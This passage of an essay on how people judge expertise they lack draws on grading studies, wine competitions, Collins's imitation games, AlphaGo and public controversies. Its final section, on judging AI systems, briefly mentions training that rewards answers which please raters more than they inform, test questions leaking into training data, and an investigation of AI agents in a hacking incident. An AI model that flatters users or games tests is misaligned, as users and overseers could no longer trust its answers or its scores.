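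Dunning's explanation is that people mark an answer wrong when it differs from their own, and this accounts for the numbers surprisingly well. Suppose that each question has five options, and that a judge who would get 12.5 out of 20 herself counts an answer as right whenever it matches hers. (Cornell students averaged 12.9 on a similar 20-question test in the 1999 paper.) A perfect test matches hers on the 12.5 questions she gets right, so she gives it 12 or 13. If errors are independent, a test with 4 right answers matches hers on 2.5 questions that both get right and 1.5 where both pick the same wrong option, so she gives it 4. (Shared mistakes were much more common in the earlier 100-question example because its questions were yes-or-no.) An unsure grader might instead play safe by giving everyone a middling mark, but that would overrate the worst student as well as underrate the best.

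The same calculation shows that a judge can underrate the best student and still pick them out. She would give a test with 16 right answers only about 10, so she would usually still put the perfect test first. As in the earlier example, shared misconceptions could reverse the order. Dunning remarked that people could not agree on the top performers, which suggests that the order did break down, but he gave no figures in the interview.

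It also gives no sample sizes. Dunning and a colleague, Cone, worked on the problem and named it the "Cassandra quandary", after the prophetess in Greek myth whose true predictions nobody believed. Dunning's *Vita* (2025) lists no research article by the two of them from 2015 onwards. The review *On Identifying Human Capital* does draw the general conclusion, and adds that following the majority can mislead a group when too few of its members can recognise the best idea. That follows if the finding is right. But the exact figures for the worst and the best student come from an interview, so they deserve less confidence than the published grading experiment.

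It is easier to find evidence that people who know more can see the errors of those who know less. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes several studies of medical training. In one, first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a video of themselves with an instructor. The students noticed about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors noticed more than six. The students caught 92% of the glove mistakes the instructors saw, but only 15% of the mistakes with swabs and 24% of those with cleaning solutions. In another, 95 medical students practised resuscitation. Three thought they had failed, but an expert examiner failed 36.

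People may overlook their own mistakes out of vanity, which makes these comparisons harder to interpret. But vanity doesn't explain why the nursing students admitted to almost all of their mistakes with gloves and so few of those with swabs. They more likely knew the rules for gloves but not for swabs.

A machine judge can show a similar pattern. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026) reports that, in a contest for AI teaching systems, an AI judge separated weak entries from the rest but was poor at ranking the strongest.

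### What people notice instead

When people cannot assess the content of advice, they may judge it by something more visible. *Tips From the Top* reports a series of studies in which 8,693 adults played a game after getting advice from earlier players. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others, but participants thought it had helped more, although nobody had told them how well their advisers had played. The best players gave more advice, and participants apparently mistook quantity for quality.

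The participants' ratings did favour the better players, because those players tended to give longer advice. The participants' mistake was about whether the advice was useful. Someone who wants to learn from a superior source is judging both how good the source is and how well it can pass on what it knows, and a sign of the first may not be a sign of the second.

Specialists also rely on visible signs when they judge one another. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and the control of animal and plant diseases. Participants briefly described their training and experience, then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer factual questions about the workshop's topic. Each workshop had five to ten questions, which asked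 for quantities and probabilities that the experts were unlikely to know by heart. Participants answered alone, saw one another's estimates and usually discussed them, then answered again.

The experts agreed closely about who would do well. In each workshop, the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was between 0.68 and 0.94, even where most participants had never met and had heard only a one-minute introduction. The ratings also rose with years of experience, but they were a poor guide to accuracy. Correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 for the first answers and from −0.12 to 0.47 for the final ones, and none was statistically significant. In Goldman's terms, the participants agreed about reputational expertise, but it was only weakly related to objective expertise.

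The ratings may still have carried some information. For the final answers, five of the six correlations linked higher ratings to greater accuracy, and the average, weighted by workshop size, was about 0.18. In a group of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and a handful of questions measures a person's accuracy only roughly. The results are compatible with a weak link between status and accuracy, but not with the strong one the experts expected.

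Colleagues sometimes do much better than this. In an interview with Gallup, Dunning describes a study in which surgical residents' opinions of their own surgical skill did not predict their results on a standardised board exam at all, but the impressions of their peers and supervisors predicted them strongly. *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a review of research on health, education and work, also finds that other people's predictions are at times more accurate than a person's own. Residents and their supervisors have presumably watched one another work for months, which is a better basis for a rating than a short speech about one's career. The supervisors were also judging people who knew less than they did. The peer ratings are more interesting, but Dunning's account does not show whether weaker residents recognised stronger ones as well as stronger residents recognised weaker ones.

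### Finding the best member of a group

Small groups provide another test, because people who solve problems together have some chance to find out who is good at them. Mannes, Soll and Larrick, in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, review studies that compared members' opinions of each other with how well each member did alone. Some studies found a weak positive correlation, while others found none or a negative one. The review's compromise is that people can reliably pick out the *better* members of a group but not the best one.

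That is roughly what one would expect if people recognise large differences and miss small ones. Mannes and colleagues point out that there may be no best member worth finding if a task is so easy or so hard that everyone does about equally well, citing *The effects of variability and expectations on utilization of member expertise* (Baumann and Bonner, 2004), among others. They add that groups go astray when members mistake confidence, talkativeness or the amount of information a person has for expertise, much as the players in *Tips From the Top* were impressed by length.

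Feedback helps people recognise expertise. Tajeddin, Safayeni and colleagues, in *The Influence of Emergent Expertise on Group Decision Processes*, gave groups a task whose correct solution the members could not readily verify. When the members learned how well they had performed, they gradually formed a view of a colleague's expertise. In effect, feedback let them judge the colleague by results instead of by their own understanding. According to Baumann and Bonner (2013), in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?*, groups that know who is good at what discuss information more thoroughly, give it more appropriate weight and generally perform better.

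### Recognising an expert and not deferring

A group can find out who its best member is and still fail to use that person's knowledge. In *Status cues and expertise assessment in groups*, Bunderson and Barton describe two steps to success, in which members first identify those who know more and then defer to them. Many experiments measure only the combined outcome, so their results don't show which step failed.

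Big Think's *To Protect Team Cohesion, We Treat All Opinions Equally* describes an experiment in which pairs of people had to find a target and agree on an answer 256 times. The weaker partner gave too much weight to their own view, and the stronger partner gave too little to theirs. This "equality bias" persisted when the researchers made the stronger partner right even more often, and when they offered money for accurate joint answers. Big Think suggests that people treat opinions as equal to keep the team together, which would mean that the weaker partners noticed the difference in ability but didn't defer. The joint answers alone can't confirm this, because weaker partners who had never noticed the difference would have behaved in the same way.

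In studies of advice, people who have already given an estimate and then hear somebody else's typically move only about 30% of the way towards it, as Mannes and colleagues report. In one study, people kept their own estimate 36% of the time, adopted the adviser's 10% of the time and came close to averaging the two estimates 18% of the time. Their choices followed their opinions of who knew more, and those opinions often wrongly favoured themselves, so what looks like stubbornness was partly a failure to recognise who knew more. People who have no estimate of their own, by contrast, give more weight to advisers who seem more expert, and if one stands out they often follow that person alone.

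To separate recognising the best member from following them, an experimenter could ask each member privately who is best and then see whom the group follows, or could announce who is best. *Strength of Weak Leaders* reports an experiment close to the second version. Teams had a leader chosen for past accuracy, for confidence or at random. When the experimenters presented the leader as somehow superior, the other members gave that person's opinion more weight. Teams with leaders chosen for accuracy or confidence did no better than teams with random leaders, and choosing for confidence may have made teams do worse, because one person could mislead everybody.

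More deference is not always an improvement, because when the answer is a number, people's errors can cancel out. If one forecaster guesses 10 too high and another 20 too low, their average is only 5 too low, which is better than either guess. Many people do not see this. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about five forecasters whose average errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and asked how large the error would be if one averaged all five forecasts. Sixty-seven said 30, which would be true only if the forecasters always erred in the same direction. A group that knows who its best member is may therefore still be right to average everyone's estimates.

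As with pooled medical diagnoses, averaging everyone's estimates works less well when the members differ greatly in skill. Mannes and colleagues therefore recommend averaging only the estimates of the three to six people who seem best. In 40 sets of laboratory estimates and about 28,000 forecasts by economists, this worked better than following the person with the best record so far. It is also easier for the judge, who only has to find several good sources, which group members can apparently do, and doesn't have to know which of them is the best.

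### Looking up and looking down

The evidence is fairly consistent that people can judge those who know less. Instructors see mistakes that trainees miss, strong students grade more accurately than weak ones, and in Dunning's account nearly everyone spots a very poor test. People can also judge those who know more to some extent. The weakest quarter of a grammar class could still put tests in roughly the right order, and group members can pick out better colleagues. People seem to do worst at judging the very best sources, but the evidence for this is thinner and has alternative explanations.

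The best performers often have similar scores, and 18 is harder to tell from 20 than 4 is from 12, whether the judge knows more or less than the people being judged. Random errors also lower the average estimate of a perfect score, because it can't be overrated. And a judge who is poor at the task may be careless or confused about everyone's work, including that of people who know even less.

To rule out these alternatives, an experimenter would have to vary the abilities of judge and judged independently. Judges of several ability levels would compare pairs of sources, some below the judge and some above, with the same gap in ability within every pair. Suppose one pair scored 4 and 8 on a test and another scored 14 and 18. If it matters whether the sources are above or below the judge, a judge who scored 11 should do much better on the lower pair, while a judge who scored 20 should do about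 equally well on both. If good performers are hard to judge because they resemble each other, both judges should do equally well on both pairs, because the gaps are the same. If some people are simply bad judges, they should do badly on both. Kruger and Dunning's 36 graders marked only five tests each, which is too little data for this comparison.

Few studies come close to this design. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) analyses thousands of ratings that designers gave each other's work, and accounts for the skill of both the rater and the designer being rated. But the designers were often competing in the same contest, which affected their ratings. A low rating for an excellent design could mean that the rater failed to recognise its quality, or that they recognised it and marked down a rival.

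All the tests of accuracy described here also require someone who already has the right answers or a score to compare with. Experimenters could test how well people judge superhuman sources by using a game such as chess, where programs play better than any human and the results show which program is stronger. They could ask players of different ratings to rank several programs from their moves, without seeing who won.

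## Can a connoisseur judge work they could not produce?

A chess player who ranks programs by their moves, a restaurant critic who can't cook, and a householder who checks the joints in his new bathroom floor are all judging work they could not produce. They rely on technical connoisseurship, a familiarity with how people use and judge such work.

### How a connoisseur judges a floor

The householder has walked on hundreds of tiled floors. He has stubbed a toe on a raised edge, heard friends complain about cracked grout, and once listened to a tiler explain that a thin strip of cut tile beside a door means that somebody didn't plan the layout. From this he has learned which differences between floors matter to the people who lay them and live with them. He checks the new floor for these and finds that the joints are even, the surface is flat, and the cut tiles are under the bath. He can see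 and feel whether a floor is even without knowing how to make it so.

A judge at a wine competition works in much the same way and may never have made wine. She has tasted thousands of wines, knows what growers and critics expect of a Zinfandel, and can name the common faults, such as the smell of wet cardboard that comes from a tainted cork. She compares each glass with those wines and gives it a gold, silver or bronze medal, or none.

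Both judges have experience of the work itself as well as of how people talk about it. According to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, however, connoisseurship depends on "interactional expertise alone", meaning fluency in the language of the field. If so, someone who had learned to talk about wine as winemakers do could judge it as well as they can.

### Passing for an expert

Collins and Evans propose, as their *strong interactional hypothesis*, that a person who has fully learned a field's language without ever doing its work would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone.

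The Cardiff group tested the idea with *imitation games*, adapted from the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence. A judge questions two hidden people, one who belongs to the judge's group and one who pretends to, and tries to tell them apart. In *Scientists Know Better Than You*, a Scientific American interview, Collins explains that they began with colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among others talking about colour. Judges with normal colour vision could not tell them from people who see colours normally. People without perfect pitch failed to pass as people who have it, which Cardiff University's *Publications* page attributes to a lack of contact, since few people have perfect pitch and others rarely spend much time with them. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, reports a later comparison in which blind people passed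 as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind only 13% of the time.

The groups were small, but the results fit the idea that people learn a way of talking by immersion. American Scientist (2008) found the experiments strange because they treat ordinary eyesight as a kind of expertise. That objection doesn't apply to the games about gravitational-wave physics, because nobody learns that physics just by growing up.

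Nine specialists judged the first of these. They knew that one of the two sets of answers came from Collins, but seven could not tell which, and the other two picked him as the physicist. The rules helped him. Collins and Evans (2015) acknowledge in *Expertise Revisited I* that the game excluded mathematics and personal questions, such as who had supervised someone's doctorate, and that the organisers edited the answers to remove stylistic giveaways.

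Fluency also let Collins take part in a technical argument. In 2000 he debated with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Barish held that the project could go ahead without more basic research on noise, because a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough and the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins, drawing on the views of a dissenting LIGO scientist, asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a way of getting more light into the detector that the full-size detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that power recycling could add new noise. But he thought the team could remove such noise with hard work, and Collins could not show otherwise. Collins had found a gap in the reasoning of someone who knew far more physics than he did, but he could not tell how much it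 mattered.

### From talking to marking

The second game, in 2015, comes closer to testing judgements of quality, because people also marked the answers. Nine people answered eight questions (Collins, 2016, *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*): three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work, and Collins himself. Markers received the 72 answers in random order and gave each between 1 mark ("does not know GW physics") and 4 ("knows GW physics"), so a respondent's highest possible total was 32.

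| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

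The specialist physicists marked their colleagues eight points above the astronomers. Social scientists who knew Collins's work marked the physicists four points higher, and other social scientists marked them two points higher. Collins concludes that all experts look the same to the public. He himself marked the physicists ten points higher, so someone who could not do a calculation in the field distinguished its specialists from people in a neighbouring field at least as sharply as the specialists did.

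Collins judged less well at the top of the scale, where he gave himself 28 and the physicists 23. One question was why anyone would build a detector underground, and he thought his answer was right and theirs was wrong. After many inquiries, he learned that his explanation, which involved wind changing the density of the air, had been correct about ten years earlier. Physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem. He had marked the physicists down because his own knowledge was slightly out of date.

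The highest rating on the scale was "knows GW physics", so it could show who belonged to the field but not who was the best physicist in it, or whether an answer was better than any specialist could give.

Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book, objects that passing an imitation game doesn't make anyone a good referee. The reviewer would sooner trust a physicist from another field, who has done physics and can handle the mathematics, than a sociologist who can talk like a specialist. Two physicists from other fields later marked the 2015 answers. One gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. The other gave every group between 17 and 19. This is some evidence against the reviewer, but only two people marked the answers, and the questions required little mathematics. Refereeing a paper can mean checking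 a calculation, which the two physicists could probably learn to do much sooner than Collins could.

The colour-blind players show why some connoisseurs need more than fluency. They can discuss red and green as well as anyone, but they may not notice a red tile in a green floor. Someone who judges floors or wines needs experience of them. Fluency is more useful for judging things made of words, such as grant applications.

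### How consistent are wine judges?

Experienced wine judges often rate the same wine inconsistently. The winemaker Robert Hodgson tested 65 to 70 judges a year at the California State Fair wine competition from 2005 to 2008 and published the results in the *Journal of Wine Economics*. Each judge tasted a series of 30 wines that included three glasses from the same bottle. Only about one judge in ten placed all three in the same medal group. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine anything from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, much as people in Dunning's account agreed about the worst students but not about the best.

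The same wine also gets different results at different competitions. In a second study, from 2009, Hodgson followed more than 4,000 wines through 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those gold medallists received no award in at least one other competition. Hodgson found that winning gold at one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold at another. Luck alone can produce many gold medallists. If every competition gave gold to one wine in ten at random, a wine entered in five competitions would have a 41% chance of winning at least once.

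This was a hard test. Producers presumably don't enter their worst wines, so the judges had to separate wines of similar quality, 30 at a time. They could easily have told any of these wines from vinegar. But buyers use medals to choose between decent wines, and these medals were close to useless for that. The householder has an easier job, because he can lay a straight edge across the tiles and get the same result twice.

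### Who sets the standard?

A drinker who likes a wine on Monday and dislikes it on Tuesday isn't wrong on either day, because wine is for people to enjoy. Collins and colleagues argue that users also help set the standard for cars and computers. This remains true however skilled the maker is. A program that designed cars better than any human engineer would still have to learn from drivers whether the seats were comfortable.

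Whether the brakes will stop the car on a wet road is a different kind of question, because the answer doesn't depend on what drivers prefer. Drivers may have learned that good brakes usually come with a firm pedal, but the firm pedal is only a proxy. When we judge whether something is true or effective, all the conventions of connoisseurship are proxies like this one.

Most outsiders can judge a physics paper only by whether it meets the conventions for how physics should look, and this proxy can fail completely. In 1996 Joe Weber, a physicist who had long claimed to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking them to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked scientists in the field about it and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost all credibility with them. Yet the paper met the conventions. Collins writes that it looks to outsiders like a potential Nobel-prize-winning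 contribution, and in 2015 it still passed the automated screening of a physics preprint server.

Public disputes often mix questions of preference with questions of fact. In the 1990s, campaigners prevented the disposal at sea of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation. According to Collins and colleagues, everyone in the technical debate eventually agreed that disposal at sea would have been better for the environment than disposal on land. Someone who thinks people should keep the sea free of their rubbish can accept this finding and still object. Collins and colleagues consider that a legitimate political aim, as long as nobody disguises it as a technical claim. A citizen can hold it without the knowledge of marine biology needed to judge which option harms more fish.

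Preferences can also depend on facts that the user doesn't know. A patient is the best judge of whether a scar bothers him, but he may be pleased with a painkiller that he would reject if he knew it was slowly damaging his kidneys. He has authority over what he wants from the drug, but he can be wrong about whether he is getting it.

### When the work is unlike anything before

People learn conventions from past work, so those conventions may mislead them about new kinds of work. The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had learned to make this kind of move, called a shoulder hit, no higher than the fourth line, because on the fifth it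 lets the opponent take too much territory along the side. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, estimated that a human would play there about one time in 10,000.

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating live, found the move very strange and said he didn't know whether it was good or bad. His fellow commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost five games to AlphaGo in 2015 and then helped its developers test it. He said it was not a human move, and he also called it beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and AlphaGo won the game.

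Redmond's answer was probably the most sensible. He could see that the move broke a convention, but he could not tell whether the move or the convention was wrong. Fan Hui may have been quicker to admire it because he had played against the program for months, had seen a wider range of its moves, and knew how strong it was. A teacher would probably have corrected a beginner who played the same move, so some of the admiration must have come from knowing who had played it.

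Go players have since revised their conventions. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported on 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They found that human play improved after superhuman programs appeared, and that moves nobody had tried before became both more common and better. But they used a superhuman Go program to measure how good each move was. Players could safely revise their taste to fit the programs because the programs win, and everyone agrees that winning is the aim of Go.

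### What is a solution for?

Mathematicians have a less simple aim. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) is a declaration by Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of the subject. Their complaint is mainly about the value of the solutions and partly about credit for earlier work. Mathematicians can often check separately whether a proof is correct.

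The medallists write that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights and interesting methods. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. But solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Mathematicians had learned from human solutions to treat solving a famous problem as a sign of important work. An AI system's solution may contain a deep new idea, or nothing that anyone can use elsewhere. Mathematicians can no longer tell which just from the fact that it solves a famous problem.

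The declaration shows people judging what work is *for*, which mathematicians can do however capable AI systems become. More than 7,000 people signed it within about a week. But other people use mathematics too. An engineer may only need to know that a theorem is true, and would welcome the "mass production" of true-or-false statements that the medallists fear.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians have already accepted computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret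 what an AI system produces, as it sometimes does with human work. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a single person must be able to grasp a whole proof, but a weaker one to the medallists' complaint about speed, because a group also needs time to understand one solution before the next hundred arrive.

Mathematicians can also be wrong about whether they have understood something. Collins illustrates this in his annotated transcript of the argument with Barish. Just before his own question about power recycling, he asks readers who have followed everything so far to work out what he should say next. If they can't, they have understood less than they thought. A mathematician could similarly test her grasp of an AI system's proof by trying to use the proof's main idea on a problem that the system has not solved.

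## What can be learned from a source's circumstances and conduct?

The householder can run his hand over the tiles, but he cannot inspect a hernia repair. He can still learn about the surgeon. She may earn more if she operates. She may have told an earlier patient that he would be back at work in a week, but it took him six. The neighbour who nursed on her ward may know what she does when something goes wrong. He can understand all of this without knowing anything about hernias.

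Goldman gives an example of how much a source's circumstances can matter. You are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of passing cars. You have no reason to doubt the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. You then lose your grounds for believing the speaker, even though you haven't checked any of the descriptions.

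The example counts against the philosopher John Hardwig's claim that laypeople who rely on experts do so blindly. The philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Goldman points out that this rule doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, though it may be a good rule for asking directions. The householder can't believe both experts, so he needs some fact that distinguishes them.

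### Living next to the plant

Sellafield, on the Cumbrian coast, is a nuclear site that reprocessed used fuel for decades. People who lived nearby had heard many official reassurances about it and seen what happened afterwards. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that they had come to distrust the plant's spokesmen, and Collins and Evans think this was reasonable. Sheep farmers on the nearby fells had a similar experience after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The government banned them from selling contaminated lambs and expected the ban to last about three weeks, but on some farms it lasted for years. The farmers could tell that the forecast was wrong without knowing how caesium moves through peat.

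This is local discrimination, and a little arithmetic explains why it works. An assurance is good evidence of safety only if the speaker would have said something else in case of danger. Suppose a spokesman says "there is no danger" on every safe day and on nine out of ten dangerous ones. The strength of his statement as evidence is the ratio

P(assurance, if safe) / P(assurance, if dangerous) = 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1.

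His assurance multiplies the odds that the plant is safe by 1.1, which barely changes them. An assurance from a spokesman who gave it on only one in ten dangerous days would multiply them by 10. The residents had, in effect, roughly estimated this ratio by comparing assurances with events over many years.

A ratio close to 1 justifies ignoring what the spokesman says, but not believing the opposite. The plant was presumably safe on most of the days when he said it was. Residents who concluded that every reassurance concealed a leak would have gone beyond their evidence.

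Local knowledge also takes time and a reason to pay attention. Someone in London could read the same press releases, but few Londoners would remember the promises in them five years later.

### Who pays?

A source's interests can be informative even to a judge who has never heard the source speak. Goldman cites research by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) on published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The sample included only 44 studies, and the 5% represents a single study.

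Suppose that the nonprofit studies are always right and that both kinds of sponsor look at similar drugs. Then 38 drugs in every 100 deserve an unfavourable report. The company-sponsored studies report unfavourably on 5 of those 38 and pass the other 95 drugs, 33 of which are poor. A reader who knew nothing about a drug would put the chance that it was poor at 38%. Reading that a company-sponsored study had not found against it should lower that estimate only slightly, to 33 in 95, or 35%.

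The second assumption may well be false. Even if the researchers are honest, companies may pay only for studies of drugs they expect to do well, or leave disappointing results unpublished. If companies pick better drugs to study, their favourable results deserve more credit than this calculation gives them. An unfavourable result from a company-sponsored study is unusually convincing because the sponsor was hoping for the opposite.

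All this depends on knowing who paid. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, and many parents refused the vaccine. Years later, the journalist Brian Deer revealed that lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers had funded some of Wakefield's research. Any parent could understand why that mattered, although it didn't prove the claim false. That took studies of large numbers of children. But the public could have judged the matter earlier. Wakefield had slight evidence linking autism to measles virus in the gut and none about the combined vaccine specifically, yet he went on recommending the single measles vaccine. Journalists could have found this out, but many gave both sides equal weight instead.

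Whistle-blowers provide the same kind of evidence from inside. Suppose the former nurse tells the householder that the surgeon's published results leave out patients who had to go back into hospital. Neither of them needs to understand the operations to see that the results are unreliable. A disclosure like this can quickly destroy a reason for trust. The absence of one is harder to interpret, because what it shows depends on how many people would have known about a problem and how free they were to speak.

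### How close must the judge be?

Collins and his colleagues think that social judgements become more reliable as the judge gets closer to the people doing the work. On this view, the least reliable judgements are those based on demeanour, which anyone with a television can assess. In the 1980s Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board had a train crash into a flask of the kind it used to transport nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman, Walter Marshall, told the public that this proved the method safe. He wore a baggy suit, had an air of "I told you so", and did not persuade people. He may indeed have glossed over some difficulties with the demonstration. But his suit and manner were the same when everything he said was true, so they were a poor guide to whether he was telling the truth.

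Watching for inconsistency is slightly better. When David Cameron, who later became Britain's prime minister, cycled to work to show concern for the environment, he was caught on camera with a chauffeur-driven car following him. This was evidence about his sincerity, not about the climate. But the Cumbrian farmers, who lived with the consequences of official advice, noticed inconsistencies that were relevant to whether the advice was good.

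Scientists themselves, who are closest of all to the work, rely on social judgements more than outsiders might expect. Collins found the reason while studying early claims to have detected gravitational waves. Physicists wanted to test a detector by seeing whether it detected waves, but they needed a working detector to know whether there were any waves to detect. Collins calls this circle the *experimenter's regress*. When somebody failed to repeat a result, the scientist who had reported it could always reply that the other experiment was careless. Physicists usually got out of the regress by judging the experimenter instead of the experiment.

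The ordering is plausible, but Collins and his colleagues support it with case histories, not measurements. The contrast between Burgman's workshops and the study of surgical residents suggests that belonging to the same field may matter less than having seen the person at work.

### When a stranger can judge well

Sometimes people a long way from the work can still reach a sound conclusion, if they rely on the right social fact.

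Physical scientists asked why they believe in the Moon landings tend to mention technical evidence, such as how dust fell in the film or the radio silence while the spacecraft was behind the Moon. Collins and Evans reply that an organisation able to fake the landings could have faked all of that. Even space experts could not rule out a hoax from such evidence at a distance. When Soviet television showed the first spacewalk in 1965, American astronauts seriously considered that it might be fake. One of them, David Scott, recalled the question "What proof do we have that this guy really went outside?"

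The better reason to believe in the landings is that so many people would have had to keep the secret, and that the Soviet Union would have exposed it gladly. Suppose each of *n* people who know a secret has a small chance *p* of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that it survives for *t* years is

(1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

If 10,000 people know a secret and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that it lasts ten years is about 1 in 22,000. If only 20 people know, the chance is 98%. These numbers are invented, and real conspirators don't decide independently, but the example shows why the argument that someone would have talked is overwhelming for the Moon landings and weak for a small laboratory. For the landings, there is a second check that doesn't depend on anyone's conscience, which is that the Soviet Union didn't dispute them.

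Judging cold fusion required a different social fact, which was what physicists now thought of it. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society with an excellent record, so someone who judged by qualifications or past success would have believed the claim. But by the late 1990s, anyone who followed the news could tell that mainstream physicists had tried to repeat the work and given up on it. Collins and Evans think that ordinary newspaper readers were better placed to judge the claim than a brilliant scientist from another planet, who would find papers on both sides in the library and not know which ones physicists still took seriously.

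Readers who relied on this fact could still have been wrong about nature, since a lone dissenter occasionally turns out to be right. Science rewards people who hold on to an unpopular idea for decades and finally prove it. A government deciding whether to build power stations can't wait that long, so it can be right to act on the majority view even while the dissenter is right to keep working.

In October 1999 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, made the opposite mistake. Doctors elsewhere had been giving the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV since 1994 to reduce the risk of their babies getting the virus. Mbeki defended the government's refusal to provide it in public hospitals by citing a "huge volume of scientific literature" that described it as dangerous. Such literature did exist, some of it by people with scientific credentials and some of it published in journals.

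Martin Weinel later examined that literature as a sociologist, without trying to settle the pharmacology. A search of medical databases found only one peer-reviewed paper from the 1990s arguing that AZT's risks outweighed its benefits, against hundreds that acknowledged risks but supported using it for this purpose. The critical paper was in a journal with little influence and a history of printing fringe research. It was published in 1999 but relied mainly on work from the 1980s and early 1990s. Its main authors sympathised with the view that nobody had proved that HIV exists, and had done no substantial research on the virus. Reviews of AZT's safety written in 2000 all ignored the paper.

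The social fact here was that specialists no longer treated the question as open. Mbeki had taken the existence of papers as a sign that specialists still disagreed, much as an outsider might have taken Joe Weber's unread 1996 paper as a sign that physicists were excited about gamma rays. Except for the reviews from 2000, Weinel's evidence was available at the time of the decision. Using it took some skill, since most people don't know how to tell a neglected journal from an important one.

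### Two honest surgeons

In each of these cases, an outsider could detect something wrong with one side: a hidden payment, an impossible secret, or a scientific community that had moved on. The householder's two surgeons may have no such problem. Suppose both are honest, both earn the same salary whether they operate or not, and the former nurse likes them equally. One of them is still better at telling which hernias need an operation, but their circumstances don't reveal which surgeon that is.

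Even a real difference in two surgeons' interests may not help a patient much in choosing between their advice. If the one who recommends the operation earns a fee for it, her recommendation is weaker evidence than it seemed. But she may also be the better surgeon, and she may be right. The patient has a reason to discount her advice but still doesn't know whether to have the operation.

The former nurse could help him more if she knew how many of each surgeon's patients had to come back. That would be evidence from outcomes, which raises separate questions about how to count and compare successes. She also told him that doctors send their own relatives to one of the surgeons, but there she is reporting the doctors' judgment of the surgery. Her knowledge of a surgeon's honesty and habits can help him rule out a bad choice, but it rarely shows which of two good surgeons is better.

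### What would local knowledge of an AI system be?

Suppose the householder also asks an AI system whether he needs the operation. None of his neighbours has worked alongside it. The developer's staff are the people closest to it, and he would like to know some of what they know.

A reader can begin with the developer's incentives. These are harder to interpret than a drug company's because they can conflict. A developer may want investors to think its models are improving quickly and regulators to think they are not improving dangerously quickly. So a reader who knows that a company has an interest in the answer may still not know which way to correct its claims.

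How the developer trained and tested the system matters for a similar reason. If training rewarded answers that human raters liked, users should expect some answers that please more than they inform, just as readers should expect favourable conclusions from company-sponsored studies. If the test questions were also in the training data, a high score is weak evidence of ability. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that people should base trust in these systems on demonstrated competence, on whether others could show their claims to be false, and on good intellectual conduct, supported by technical records of where information came from. They all work at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so they have an interest in people trusting AI, but they also ask developers to do more testing, which they would be less likely to do if they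 only wanted trust.

A record of incidents is closer to what the people near Sellafield had. The home page of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists an independent investigation of how AI agents behaved and reasoned in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Outsiders can learn from an incident like this without understanding how the agents work. But a long list of incidents can be a sign of candour, because a developer that looks hard for problems and publishes them will have a longer list than one that doesn't look.

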